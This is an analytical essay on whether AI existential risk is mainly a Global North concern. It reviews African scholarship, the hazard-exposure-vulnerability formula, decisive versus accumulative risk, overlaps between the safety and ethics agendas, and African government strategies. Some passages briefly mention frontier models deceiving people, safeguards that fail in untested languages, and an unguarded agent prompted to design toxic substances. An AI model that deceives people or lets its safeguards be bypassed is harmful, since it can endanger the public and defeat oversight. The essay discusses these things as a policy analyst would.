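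Bostrom says that classifying a future as a flawed realisation requires a value judgement and that the concept of existential risk is therefore partly evaluative, so Singh and Vale are entitled to judge differently. But he also writes that a delay of even several million years before humanity gets on the right track is "brief" in this context. On that timescale, three centuries of misery in the Global South, followed by recovery, would not come close to qualifying as a flawed realisation. This weakens Singh and Vale's use of his category, though many readers will think it is a stronger objection to Bostrom.

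### Model risk and deployment risk

A more recent version of the argument comes from Liz Orembo, who works for Research ICT Africa, a policy research organisation based in Cape Town, and sits on the technical committee developing Kenya's AI policy. *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms* (Orembo, 2026) argues that most international safety work assesses model risk, while many of the harms that Africans experience are deployment risks.

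Orembo gives four examples. A credit-scoring system quietly shuts informal workers out of finance. A government introduces a digital identity programme that citizens cannot meaningfully refuse. An automated welfare system cuts someone off with no way to appeal. A medical translation model fails in a language nobody tested it on. She gives no figures for how common such failures are, though other researchers have measured some of the biases behind them. She grants that these risks may look ordinary elsewhere, but calls them existential because of their "slow violence", meaning damage that builds up without any single dramatic event.

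She calls deception, weapons, cyberattacks and loss of human control "legitimate concerns" that deserve serious attention. But she argues that a model can pass every test for those dangers and still do harm when a company exports it, because the same model is then used in a different society.

The reason is that safety rules assume conditions that some countries lack. Suppose a developer admits in a published report that its model is unreliable in some languages. In a country with working courts, a strong data protection authority and a vigorous press, a journalist may notice, a regulator may investigate and an injured person may sue. Where those institutions are weak, the same report has no consequences. Orembo adds that rule-makers assume reliable electricity and internet access, as well as formal employment, which leaves the records that automated systems rely on. She wants African institutions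 to produce their own safety evidence, possibly through a regional institute.

Her article responded to the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which the UN opened in Geneva on 6 July 2026. Guterres argued there that if countries align on how they test systems, measure risk and assign responsibility, safety will travel with the technology. Orembo thinks this assumes that countries already agree on what safety is. By her account, the organisers framed the safety session around interoperability (making national rules compatible), so the definition of safety hardly came up. Scientists warned that frontier models had shown they could deceive people, and a middle group of countries asked for common standards. Most governments from the Global South talked about power and capacity. A Pakistani delegate objected that a small group of countries and companies was writing the standards, and a South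 African speaker demanded frameworks that reflect conditions in developing countries. Costa Rica's science minister said that when AI infrastructure is concentrated in a few places, so is the evidence about AI's risks.

But the safety session was only part of the event. Guterres named safety, human rights, capacity and transparency as priorities, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for safe, inclusive AI benefiting all* (2026), and the agenda included sessions on closing the gap between countries in access to AI. So the dialogue took up many of the Southern governments' concerns, but under headings other than safety. Orembo would probably reply that this is the problem, because the headings influence which risks the safety institutes test for.

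She supports her argument with a report that a new UN scientific panel presented at the dialogue. She says it contains cases in which machines translated "antibiotics" as "insecticides", a mistake that could kill a patient. The executive summary of the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) supports her general point. The panel found that AI's risks are unevenly distributed, and that most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess frontier models. They depend on systems they "cannot build, inspect, audit or fully adapt to local context".

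But the panel's work is hard to use as support for calling these failures existential. The panel lists eight of its 40 members under African countries, and one of its two chairs is Yoshua Bengio, who signed the extinction statement. In the summary, the members use "catastrophic" for what might follow if AI's capabilities keep outpacing people's ability to manage the risks. Their examples are novices using AI for cyberattacks or biological weapons and the lack of reliable ways to control highly autonomous systems. They treat unequal capacity as a serious problem but don't call it catastrophic.

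### One hazard, two countries

Disaster researchers have a simple way to express the idea behind both Orembo's article and Singh and Vale's essay. Three legal scholars then at the University of Copenhagen brought it into the study of existential risk. Liu, Lauta and Maas (2018), in *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, treat risk as a product of three factors:

Risk = hazard × exposure × vulnerability

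The hazard is the external source of danger. Vulnerability is a weakness in the social, political, economic or legal system that makes people more likely to succumb to the hazard. Exposure is how much the two come into contact. An earthquake is a hazard, but it threatens a town only if the town lies in the earthquake zone (exposure) and its buildings or institutions can fail in a quake of that size (vulnerability).

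Liu and colleagues give the formula without units, so anyone applying it has to choose how to measure each term. Suppose two countries buy the same automated welfare system from the same supplier, and each year there is a one in five chance that a faulty update wrongly stops people's payments. Exposure is the number of people who depend on the system. Vulnerability is the share of them who would suffer serious harm, such as going hungry, before anyone corrected the mistake. All the numbers here are invented.

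| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard (chance of a faulty update in a year) | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Exposure (people who depend on the system) | 1,000,000 | 500,000 |
| Vulnerability (share seriously harmed if it fails) | 0.01 | 0.30 |
| Risk (expected number seriously harmed in a year) | 2,000 | 30,000 |

Country A has an appeals office, emergency payments and claimants with some savings. Country B has none of these, so its risk is fifteen times as high, although it has half as many claimants and uses identical software. A safety test in the supplier's home country measures only the hazard. If the supplier halved the chance of a faulty update, Country B's expected number would fall to 15,000. If Country B instead set up an appeals office that cut vulnerability from 0.30 to 0.03, the number would fall to 3,000. This example illustrates Orembo's argument, which seems clearly correct about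 where harm comes from.

The formula gives less support for calling these harms "existential". It calculates how many people in Country B are harmed, but not whether they or their country can recover. Liu and colleagues use the framework to ask what might end or permanently cripple humanity. Singh and Vale apply it to parts of humanity, which is legitimate but changes what "existential" refers to.

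Liu and colleagues accept that a few hazards, such as a physics experiment that makes the region around Earth uninhabitable, are so enormous that exposure and vulnerability hardly matter. If a superintelligence set out to kill everyone and could do it, the whole population would be exposed and vulnerability would be close to 1 in both countries. Country A's appeals office would not help, and only reducing the hazard itself would protect anybody. People who fear superintelligence think it is this kind of hazard, which helps explain why they focus so heavily on the model.

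### How ordinary harms could add up to collapse

Another argument links present harms to existential risk without redefining the term. Liu and colleagues argue that civilisation could end in a "boring apocalypse", in which a fairly minor shock brings down an already fragile system. Unemployment, automated cyberattacks and computer-generated propaganda would not kill everyone, but they might damage cooperation between states so badly that governments could no longer deal with an engineered pandemic or climate change.

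Atoosa Kasirzadeh of Carnegie Mellon University in the United States has developed this idea furthest. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts two hypotheses. The decisive hypothesis is that a single abrupt event, such as a takeover by a superintelligence, ends humanity or ruins its prospects. The accumulative hypothesis is that many smaller disruptions interact over the years and weaken society's ability to recover, until some trigger causes an irreversible collapse.

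Kasirzadeh illustrates this argument with a story set in 2040. Convincing fakes have made rational public debate nearly impossible. Criminals hijack household devices to attack power grids. Mass surveillance has led people to censor themselves, a prediction she supports partly with interviews that Murray and colleagues carried out in Uganda and Zimbabwe. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the world economy has split into an American bloc and a Chinese one. Civilisation survives all of this, but then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. Markets crash, riots break out, and people ignore appeals for calm because they have learned to distrust everything they see. Governments are too busy at home to coordinate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

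Each step is believable, but the story supports the hypothesis less well than it could, because the trigger is supposed to be modest and an attack that blacks out three continents is enormous. To the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without humanity dying out, Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, as COVID-19 showed when a local outbreak disrupted economies everywhere. That explains why a collapse would spread, but not why the survivors could never rebuild. Bostrom had pointed out this gap in 2013. He expected that people would eventually rebuild even after a global nuclear war, so anyone who predicts a permanent collapse needs to explain what would stop them.

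Kasirzadeh acknowledges that researchers do not yet know how to tell when a disruption has become critical, how to map the feedback between different harms, or how to estimate the probability that they will combine into a general failure. Until they do, it is hard to say what evidence would count against the hypothesis, because almost any harm can look like a step towards collapse. She sees no inherent reason to think it less plausible than the decisive hypothesis. She may be right, but both could be improbable. She also offers a weaker version that is considerably easier to believe, in which the harms add up to a catastrophe but not an existential one.

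Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022), writing from universities in Sweden and the United States, take a more cautious position in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*. They use the philosopher Toby Ord's concept of an existential risk factor, which is something that might not destroy humanity itself but makes an existential catastrophe more likely or harder to respond to. The standard example is a war between great powers, which could lead to the use of nuclear or biological weapons. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen argue that existing AI is already such a factor. Recommendation algorithms spread false claims about vaccines, which would weaken the response to a deadlier pandemic, and rivalry over AI tempts states and companies to cut corners on safety. The paper traces these causal paths without measuring them, but none depends on AI more powerful than that of 2022.

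This argument gives someone who cares only about extinction a reason to care about some present harms. It does much less to support the present-harms-first critique, because it weighs harms by how much they threaten global stability. By that measure, disinformation in a nuclear power matters a great deal. A lender's software turning down a Kenyan trader matters very little, as does a patient taking the wrong medicine because of a bad translation, unless the same failure lets an epidemic spread. Outbreaks do give the rest of the world a stake in African health systems. But most of the damage that Orembo describes would matter just as much if it affected no one outside the country, and an argument based on global collapse cannot explain why.

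### Whether a local harm can be existential

The best argument for using "existential" more widely begins with genocide, which Bostrom classes as local. A people that loses its members, language and institutions loses its entire future, and Bostrom thinks that kind of loss is what makes extinction so terrible. Defining existential harm by the fate of humanity rather than the fate of a people is a choice, made mostly by people whose own groups had not come close to disappearing. Some researchers within the field also think its concepts are too narrow. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2021) call for the field to diversify its definitions.

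The definition of existential risk has large consequences in Bostrom's system. He estimates that Earth could support at least 10 million billion future human lives. Cutting the risk of losing them by a millionth of a percentage point would then save at least 100 million lives in expectation. With numbers this large, almost any existential risk outweighs almost any other harm, which helps explain why critics want present harms to count as existential.

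Calling a present harm "existential" does not give it the priority Bostrom gives to extinction, because his result depends on the number of lives he puts into the calculation. If Country B's 30,000 claimants suffer an "existential" harm, there are still 30,000 of them, and he would still rank that harm far below a tiny change in the probability of extinction. Critics who object to that ranking need to reject the calculation itself, as Jecker and colleagues and Tumilty do.

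The wider usage also obscures whether a harm can be reversed. A lender can reverse its decision, a court can restore a welfare payment, and engineers can fix a translation model, although a patient's death is permanent. Orembo's proposals make sense because people can correct most of these failures once they discover them, whereas nobody could correct extinction. The harms also need different remedies, since an appeals office cannot contain a dangerous model and a pause in frontier research would not get claimants a hearing. Orembo's own distinction between model risk and deployment risk separates these problems, which makes it more useful than calling them all "existential".

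Defenders of the wider usage still have a good reply, which is to specify whose existence is at stake. "Existential for humanity" and "existential for this community" are both clear, and the second can be literally true without implying the first. For example, a mine could destroy the whole way of life of a small group that depends on one river, and that loss would be existential for the group. But applying the term to AI in this way requires evidence, in each case, that AI threatens the survival of a particular population and that the loss would be permanent. Singh and Vale provide no such evidence for any population they mention. Orembo's cases support a different claim, that ordinary software can ruin people's lives in places where nobody has the power to correct it.

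## The reply that the two agendas are compatible

The most detailed African proposals on AI safety assume that harms can belong on the same agenda as extinction without being existential. Under these proposals, governments would prepare for catastrophe while dealing with the damage AI does now. Writers in Europe and the United States have also argued that the two agendas are compatible, but the African version is better for testing the idea because it specifies what governments should build.

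### One African agenda for both kinds of risk

Samuel Segun and Rachel Adams, of the Global Center on AI Governance in South Africa, and their colleagues count both social and existential harms as part of AI safety. On this view, someone who checks a lender's software for bias and someone who tests whether a model deceives its operators can both be working in the field. The paper's definition covers only frontier models, but many of its examples, such as police cameras in Uganda, involve much simpler systems.

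They take their three classes of risk from the *International AI Safety Report 2025*, whose chair was Yoshua Bengio:

- Malicious use is deliberate harm. OpenAI, for instance, banned accounts that had used ChatGPT to write comments meant to influence Ghana's presidential election.
- Malfunction is technical failure, as when a power cut stops a diagnostic tool in the middle of its work.
- Systemic risk comes from the wider effects of AI on society. Ghana earns about $200 million from outsourced office work, some of which chatbots could take over.

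The paper includes existential risk in its definition but barely mentions it afterwards. One heading in its list of risks mentions "loss of control", but the text under it is about drones, private military contractors and armed groups that might hijack AI-enabled weapons. Nothing in the list describes an AI system escaping human control or humanity dying out. The paper therefore shows that African researchers can fit both concerns under one definition, but it says little about how to divide the work between them, and a critic who puts present harms first could accept nearly all of it.

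Darlington Akogo, who runs the Ghanaian company minoHealth AI, spoke at a webinar on the paper in September 2025. According to Research ICT Africa's *African perspectives are missing from AI safety*, he described prompting an AI agent called Moremi Bio, without safety guardrails, to design toxic substances. He warned that people who wait for a disaster may lose the chance to act. Such a design is still far from a weapon, since someone has to make the substance and release it. Scott Timcke of Research ICT Africa, who co-wrote the paper, agreed that nobody should neglect the danger, but added that AI safety without justice protects only some people.

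The paper's best-known figure is that only 11 of the 41 African states measured (26.8%) showed any activity on AI safety, accuracy or reliability. It comes from the Global Index on Responsible AI, a survey that Adams and several of her co-authors produced. The bar was low, since a country counted if the researchers found evidence of a government framework, a government action or an initiative by a non-state group. Kenya was the only country with evidence of all three, and part of its evidence was a passage in a digital plan calling for a future AI strategy. Data collection ran from November 2021 to November 2023, so it missed South Africa's draft AI policy framework and the African Union's continental strategy, both from 2024. The figure is good evidence that few African governments had started work on AI safety by the time of the Bletchley summit, but we can learn almost nothing from it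 about their views on extinction.

Segun and colleagues propose five things:

1. Governments should base AI rules on human rights and give the communities affected a say.
2. An African AI Safety Institute should test locally built models and obtain enough computing power to evaluate frontier ones. In August 2025 no such institute existed on the continent.
3. Schools, universities and civil society groups should teach the public how AI works and what can go wrong.
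4. An early warning system should detect deepfakes and organised disinformation, with tests in more than 25 African languages.
5. The African Union should hold a yearly forum on AI safety and security, which would report on incidents and bargain collectively with foreign technology companies.

Most of this would help with both agendas, though the fourth proposal could make another present harm worse. It is a system that would scan social media, messages and radio for inflammatory stories and alert the authorities and others. Segun and colleagues themselves warn about governments that spy on their opponents, and they report that Nigeria's government asked Twitter for the means to delete users' posts. A government like that could use the system against its critics. Segun and colleagues want human rights safeguards throughout, but they don't say who would run the system.

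### What counts as a severe risk in a small economy

*Assessing the Case for Africa-Centric AI Safety Evaluations* (Ireri, Abungu and colleagues, 2026) discusses catastrophe in more depth. Both lead authors work at the ILINA Program, an AI safety research group in Nairobi, and Cecil Abungu is also at Cambridge. A safety evaluation starts from a way AI could cause harm and tests whether a model makes that harm possible. Ireri and colleagues argue that Western developers design these tests for Western conditions and so miss some of the ways a disaster could happen in Africa.

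Part of the problem is how developers define a disaster. In the versions of their safety frameworks that the paper cites, Anthropic and OpenAI set the threshold at thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Ireri and colleagues compare what a $200 billion loss would do to the United Kingdom and Kenya. The United Kingdom would lose about 6% of a year's output and could cover most of the loss from its $175 billion in reserves and borrow the rest. Kenya would lose about one and a half times its annual output and has $10 billion in reserves. They therefore propose counting economic damage as critical once it reaches 5% of a country's GDP. The table applies this rule to three of the countries they mention, using their GDP figures.

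| | GDP | $200 billion compared with GDP | 5% of GDP | $1 billion compared with GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | $3.6 trillion | 6% | $180 billion | 0.03% |
| Kenya | $130 billion | 154% | $6.5 billion | 0.8% |
| São Tomé and Príncipe | $822 million | 243 times GDP | $41 million | 122% |

The 5% rule would barely change the threshold for Britain but would lower it about thirtyfold for Kenya. California and New York have already passed laws with a much lower threshold of $1 billion. That is less than 5% of Kenya's GDP, but more than São Tomé produces in a year. In a very large economy, a percentage can set the threshold too high. In the United States, 5% of GDP is well over a trillion dollars, so a cyberattack that cost Americans $500 billion and killed nobody would not qualify. Using either the fixed sum or the percentage, whichever is lower, would avoid both problems.

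The change might make less practical difference than one would expect from these numbers. Developers test for capabilities, such as help with biological weapons, and do not add up the likely damage country by country. A disaster that killed thousands of Kenyans would already count as catastrophic under the existing rules. The new threshold matters mainly for purely economic disasters, such as an attack that shut down a mobile payment network.

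The taxonomy has three parts. The first is the outcome, which is either the loss of 5% of GDP or the death or grave injury of thousands of people over months, or of hundreds within weeks. Ireri and colleagues chose these numbers by looking at recent African atrocities, including the killing of hundreds of civilians in the Ethiopian town of Axum in about a day. The second part is the combination of hazard, vulnerability and exposure that Liu and colleagues used. To show why all three matter, Ireri and colleagues describe the World Health Organization's campaign against malaria in the 1950s and 1960s. Health workers sprayed insecticide in much the same way everywhere. The campaign eliminated malaria in many regions but failed in Africa, where the hazard was the same but health systems were much weaker.

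The third part sets two conditions that separate severe risks from other kinds. Amplification means that the harm would not have reached the threshold without frontier AI. Suddenness means that it arrives too fast for ordinary institutions to cope. These conditions are meant to direct scarce money to the worst dangers, but they exclude a great deal. A thousand deaths spread over a decade would be a "societal impact", to be handled by other methods. Orembo's "slow violence" is outside the taxonomy almost by definition. The earlier example of a faulty welfare system that seriously harms 30,000 people a year would also be excluded, because the software need not be frontier AI and hunger might not count as grave injury.

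Amplification would also be hard to prove in some of the cases that most worry the authors. They fear that armed groups will use AI to write incitement aimed at local ethnic divisions. But the massacres they used to set their thresholds all happened without frontier AI, so investigators of a future massacre would struggle to show that it could not have happened without it.

Their case for testing in African conditions is stronger. In January 2026 the Gates Foundation and OpenAI announced a $50 million plan to put AI tools into 1,000 clinics in Rwanda and other African countries. Only 40% of health facilities in sub-Saharan Africa have reliable electricity. The region has 1.55 doctors, nurses and midwives per 1,000 people, and the World Health Organization considers 4.45 necessary. A model that performs well in a Boston hospital, where several people may notice its mistakes, could be much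 more dangerous in a clinic with one nurse, whether those mistakes kill individual patients or let an epidemic spread.

Ireri and colleagues looked for a specifically African form of misalignment, in which an AI system pursues something other than what people intended, and concluded that there is none. A model that exploits a badly chosen target will do so in Lagos as well as in London. But unfamiliar languages and conditions may expose faults that developers elsewhere have missed.

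In a third paper, *Building regional capacity for AI safety and security in Africa* (2025), Wiaterek, Abungu and Okolo expect advanced AI to hit Africa harder than other regions and call for African expertise to deal with it. Abungu is an author of all three papers, and several others worked on two. The papers are good evidence that African researchers can hold both concerns at once, but they come from a fairly small circle and should not be treated as independent of one another.

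### Agreeing on a policy without agreeing on the reason

Outside Africa, the reply has often been simpler. Heather Ashby, a security specialist in Washington, D.C., says in *Pitting Existential Risks Against Near-Term AI Risks is a False Dichotomy* that governments should deal with both kinds of risk and stop arguing that limited resources force them to choose. She wants both taken up by the United Nations and the Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of states, mostly from the Global South, that Uganda had recently begun to chair. This would give African governments more influence than they had at Bletchley. But she doesn't explain why resources would stop being limited, so governments would still have to choose what to fund.

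*Bridging the Gap*, by Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas (2021), offers a better theory. Maas also helped develop the "boring apocalypse" argument. The paper borrows an idea from constitutional law, the incompletely theorised agreement, in which people agree on a practice without agreeing on why it is right. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights is an example. Governments with incompatible religions and philosophies could agree that torture is wrong, although they would not have agreed on why.

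Stix and Maas think this method suits cases where the underlying disagreement will not end soon and the practical problem is urgent. They suggest four areas in which people worried about present AI and people worried about future AI could agree: caution in publishing research that others might misuse, rules for military AI, protection of public debate from disinformation, and limits on the use of AI to watch or steer citizens. For example, a Ugandan activist and a longtermist could support the same law limiting surveillance, the activist because the police are arresting protesters and the longtermist out of fear that a government might use the same tools to stay in power forever.

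They also argue that a divided field loses influence. They say a public quarrel in 2003 between two leading figures in nanotechnology hurt that field, whereas scientists who united against missile defence systems helped bring about the 1972 treaty limiting those systems. But three historical cases chosen because they fit the argument can't show that unity generally works. They also don't say what the weaker partner gives up by joining.

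Stix and Maas acknowledge weaknesses in their proposal. An agreement without shared reasons can collapse when circumstances change, because nobody has worked out where it ends. It can also close a debate too early. They think the worst case is an agreement on something vague, such as "responsible AI", that commits nobody to anything. This danger is real in Africa, where governments have written about AI safety faster than they have hired people to enforce it. *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* (2026), a study of AI policy on the continent, finds that the safety language in national strategies probably goes beyond what institutions there can carry out.

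### Three meanings of "compatible"

The word "compatible" hides three separate claims, and evidence for one is often presented as if it supported the others.

The weakest version of this reply is that the two concerns do not contradict each other. This is true, since a person can believe both that Kenyan lending apps treat borrowers unfairly and that a superintelligence might kill everyone, and neither belief makes the other less likely. But the present-harms-first critique is a claim about priority, and only one of the two concerns can come first. Showing that they are compatible is therefore no argument against putting present harms first.

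Roytburg and Miller go further than saying the two agendas are compatible, writing that "a truly safe system must be just". This claim depends on an unusually broad meaning of "safe". A facial recognition system that reliably finds the protesters a dictator wants to arrest is robust and under its operators' control, so it is safe in the engineers' sense even though it is unjust.

A more useful claim is that the two agendas share remedies, so that one law or institution reduces both kinds of risk. This can be true of some measures and not others, so each has to be checked. The remaining claim, that the agendas do not compete for money and attention, has to be tested with evidence about budgets and news coverage. Even a shared remedy would not rule out competition, because two groups that want the same testing institute may still disagree about what it should test first.

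### Measures that serve both agendas

Independent testing is the best candidate for a shared remedy. Orembo worries about medical translation models that fail in languages nobody has tested. Ireri and colleagues worry that a model's safeguards may not hold in every language, so someone could get help with a toxic agent by asking in a different one. Both problems can come from too little testing in a given language, and the same team of Hausa or Amharic speakers could look for both. The *African Trust & Safety LLM Benchmark* from GSMA, the mobile phone industry's trade association, already covers unsafe medical advice and misinformation alongside cybersecurity and extremism.

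Critics answer that safety researchers rarely test for the harms that matter to Black people. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten leading AI conferences between 2020 and 2025. Safety papers grew from 0.5% of the total to 6.4%, overtaking ethics papers. Of the 2,182 safety papers, eight mentioned race in the abstract and none named Black or African-diaspora communities. About 94% used automated measurements, while 0.4% used audits and 0.8% drew on systems in use. Silva and Oduro also report that most developers' safety frameworks contain nothing that would trigger action over discrimination, though NVIDIA and Cohere are exceptions.

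Their definition of safety puts most work on social bias under ethics, so some of this result follows from how they sorted the papers. They admit this, and they also counted the evidence and vocabulary that papers used, which depend less on the label. They read only titles and abstracts. Even so, the numbers are low enough to support their main point that "testing" means different things to different researchers. A shared institute that inherited the safety field's habits would run benchmarks and seldom visit a clinic. Yet surprisingly, only 28 of the safety papers, or 1.3%, were mainly about AI control, scheming, dangerous capabilities or biological risk. Much safety work appears outside conferences, but within them researchers largely neglected catastrophic risks as well.

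Incident reporting would help both sides for a similar reason. If hospitals had to report every serious AI error, a regulator might learn that a model was confusing two drugs in Yoruba, and engineers might learn something about how such models fail. Yet Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found little shared interest in it. Among the few papers that tried to connect the two fields, 13 of 38 from the safety side but only one of 21 from the ethics side discussed the knowledge and powers that public oversight needs, a theme that includes auditing and incident reporting. Ethics researchers seem to have missed an opportunity here, but critics have a fair objection to how lawmakers define an incident. According to Ireri and colleagues, a safety incident under New York's law involves at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The drug error would not qualify unless it caused harm on that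 scale. A shared system needs a much lower threshold, like the one airlines use when they report near misses.

The two agendas overlap less on liability. A developer that must pay for the damage its model does has a reason to be careful about everything from unfair loans to cyberattacks. But a company can't pay out more than it owns, so the threat of damages does little to deter it from risking a catastrophe that would bankrupt it many times over, and after human extinction nobody would be left to sue. Critics can also reply that a trader in Kisumu who is denied a loan may never learn that software made the decision, and may not be able to afford a case against a company in California. Liability works best for harms that are large enough to justify a lawsuit but small enough for the defendant to cover.

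### Measures that set them against each other

Some safeguards harm the people whom ethics researchers want to protect. Filters that remove toxic language are a standard safety measure, and Silva and Oduro cite several studies in which such filters were unfair to speakers of African American English. Engineers can reduce this problem with better data and testing, but other conflicts are harder to solve through engineering.

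The most serious conflict between the two agendas is over open-weight models, whose trained parameters are published so that anyone can download, run and change them. A developer cannot recall such a model once people have copied it, and users can remove its safeguards. For someone worried about engineered pandemics, this is a strong reason to forbid the release of the most capable models. For an African developer, a downloadable model may be the only one that can be adapted to local needs without permission from a foreign company. Segun and colleagues, themselves African, provide evidence for both sides. They say that models adapted locally with local data are more likely to be accurate and relevant. They also report that investigators had archived more than 5,000 pieces of AI-generated content from terrorist and extremist groups, and they name African groups that use open tools for propaganda.

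Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh compared how often papers raised 15 themes and found that only openness differed significantly according to how the papers engaged with the other field. They think the central disagreement is over how much centralised control of AI is justified. A compromise would restrict only models with clearly dangerous capabilities and leave the rest open. That would work while the models African developers need are well below the danger line, but open models keep improving. Companies could offer cheap access to closed models instead, and Ireri and colleagues recommend grants and access programmes for African researchers. Critics reply that a company can withdraw this access whenever its strategy changes, which is the dependence they have complained about since Birhane's first article. The two agendas do conflict here, and those who call them compatible have no good answer yet.

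Pauses in frontier development divide people in a less obvious way. Roytburg and Miller cite support for the 2023 pause letter as a sign of common ground, but Gebru and her co-authors had attacked its reasoning within days. A pause would not take any biased products off the market, but it would slow the growth of data centres, and the University of Cape Town's *AI Safety in Africa* (2025) asks whose water they will use. Gebru and Torres want researchers to stop trying to build general AI, which goes further than a six-month halt. Africa has less than 1% of the world's supercomputers, according to Segun and colleagues, so a limit on the largest training runs would stop almost no African projects. It would, however, delay better models, including models that handle African languages well. A health minister who wants those tools would have a serious objection, but it would be an argument for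 faster development, not for putting present harms first.

The last conflict is over officials' time. According to Segun and colleagues, 36 African countries have data protection laws, but enforcement is weak. Ireri and colleagues want African governments to write detailed safety evaluation requirements into their AI laws, in proportion to the risk. In a small data protection authority, reading the resulting evaluation reports would take inspectors away from their work on lending apps. A regional institute could save a lot of duplicated work by reading the reports once for everybody, and Wiaterek and colleagues suggest that the Africa AI Council begin with a temporary working group. But the institute would recruit from the same small number of specialists, and the best of them might leave national regulators to join it.

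Defenders of compatibility can reply that ordinary regulation already protects against catastrophe. *The AI safety conversation is missing 1.4 billion people*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that one neglected route to disaster is the gradual loss of human oversight in places where regulators are weak. If that is right, hiring more inspectors to investigate lending apps is also work on catastrophic risk. Critics could accept this argument, since it would mean that a government with money for only one office should start with one that deals with present harms.

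## Where African governments, researchers and publics stand

Judging by what they publish, most African governments want above all to get AI into use, and their leaders often warn about missing its benefits. Governments seldom present their choice as one between present harms and catastrophe. Many African scholars are far warier of rapid adoption, so neither group can speak for "the African view" of existential risk.

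### What governments say about AI

*Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?*, by Osaremen Iluobe and Kisso Selvan, who give University of Pennsylvania and Cambridge addresses respectively, provides the most systematic evidence. It examines 35 speeches, press releases and other statements that ten African states and the African Union made between 2023 and 2026, and a separate set of national AI strategies and policy frameworks. The introduction puts the number of countries with strategies at twelve, but the methods and results sections both list thirteen, plus the African Union.

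Iluobe and Selvan rated the documents by hand because the collection was too small and varied for software to classify reliably. They scored each strategy on its tone, how much it emphasized development, how prominently it featured safety, and how detailed its plans were for implementing and enforcing policy. They also sorted the speakers into three groups. "Development Champions" treat AI mainly as a source of growth, "Governance Advocates" stress ethics and regulation, and "Strategic Balancers" combine the two.

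All 14 strategies rated high for their emphasis on development. Nigeria connects AI to its ambition of becoming a trillion-dollar economy, and Rwanda wants to be the continent's AI hub. Benin and Mauritania, which have much less digital capacity, describe AI in similar terms. The ratings for safety varied much more.

| Safety rating | National and African Union strategies | Speeches and statements |
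|---|---|---|
| High | Morocco, Nigeria | Morocco |
| Medium-high | Ethiopia, Ghana, Kenya, Rwanda, African Union | Kenya, South Africa, African Union |
| Medium | South Africa | Ghana, Nigeria, Rwanda |
| Low | Benin, Côte d'Ivoire, Egypt, Mauritania, Senegal, Zambia | Côte d'Ivoire, Ethiopia, Uganda, Zambia |

Nine countries and the African Union appear in both columns. Four of those countries score lower for their speeches than for their strategies, and only South Africa scores higher. Since strategies often promise more than governments can carry out, the speeches may be a better guide to what leaders care about. Morocco is the main exception to the general enthusiasm. It has stressed the dangers of advanced AI more than any other African country, and is the only one whose speeches did not score high on development.

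When governments do discuss risk, they usually mean disinformation, privacy, bias, cybersecurity and lost jobs. Iluobe and Selvan call these "proximate" risks and find that governments say almost nothing about structural ones. Their structural category includes advanced systems that pursue goals at odds with human welfare, but it is much broader than existential risk. For example, a government could worry a great deal about its dependence on American cloud companies without thinking about extinction.

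Iluobe and Selvan's finding also depends on how they sorted the documents. They report that Kenya's strategy lists "data colonialism" and platform power among its governance challenges. Both are about who controls the technology, so another reader might have counted them as structural. They conclude that existing strategies seem to give structural risks "no attention at all", which goes further than their results.

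Another reason for caution is that the paper uses only thirty-five statements from eleven sources, about three each, so one speech at an investment fair could change a country's rating. The collection includes only statements whose main subject was AI, and it omits some because of language. The paper reports no test of whether a second reader would have given the same scores. Its authors also have their own position. They thank attendees at the 2026 Effective Altruism Global conference in London, and they end by urging African governments to take structural risk more seriously. The high scores for development are hard to doubt, but a reader worried about data workers might have rated safety quite differently.

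Iluobe and Selvan did not rate any European or North American governments, so their results cannot show that African governments care less about extinction than others do. This is the study's biggest limitation as a test of whether existential risk is a Northern concern. They acknowledge that putting adoption before governance is not unique to Africa. Even the governments that met at Bletchley left the word "extinction" out of their declaration.

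One explanation for why African governments say so little about the largest risks is that safety is a luxury they can afford only after meeting basic needs. Iluobe and Selvan cite the Nigerian businessman Tony Elumelu, who holds that Africa should not even be talking about AI while it lacks electricity. They think this explanation is incomplete, because Africa already faces surveillance and disinformation, and because technology companies influence which problems governments treat as important. They add that immediate risks fit existing laws and have identifiable victims, sometimes including politicians themselves, as with deepfakes.

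Another possible reason is lack of influence. A minister in Lusaka can do something about power cuts but almost nothing about how a laboratory in California trains its next model. Even a minister who took extinction seriously might sensibly give priority to electricity. Iluobe and Selvan respond that structural risks need international rules, that a few countries are writing those rules now, and that countries that join late will find them hard to change. If that is right, African governments have more to gain from acting together than from writing about superintelligence in their national plans.

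### Risk in the African Union's strategy

The African Union's *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, which its Executive Council adopted in Accra in July 2024, is mainly a development plan. It suggests that generative AI could add $110 billion to $220 billion a year to African GDP. This range is based on the assumption that Africa would capture 5% of a global McKinsey estimate, so it is an illustration rather than a forecast.

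The drafters divide the main risks into four groups:

- Environmental risks include carbon emissions, electronic waste and the use of scarce water to cool data centres.
- System-level risks are bias, discrimination and the loss of privacy.
- Structural risks are wider gender gaps, lost jobs, unequal access to AI and threats to intellectual property.
- Risks to African values include disinformation, foreign influence on democracy and the misuse of indigenous knowledge.

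Nothing on this list concerns an AI system escaping human control. The African Union uses "structural" mostly for inequality and jobs, while Iluobe and Selvan use it for concentrated power and lost oversight, so comparing the two documents by their labels would be misleading.

A later section on safety begins with cybersecurity, meaning keeping intruders out and preventing data breaches. It then describes digital, political and physical threats from generative AI. Here the drafters cite a British government paper written for the Bletchley summit, so they relied partly on a Northern source even for African safety. They also warn that a military AI system could wrongly predict an attack, leading each side to raise its readiness in response to the other. This escalation could kill a great many people even if no machine had hostile goals.

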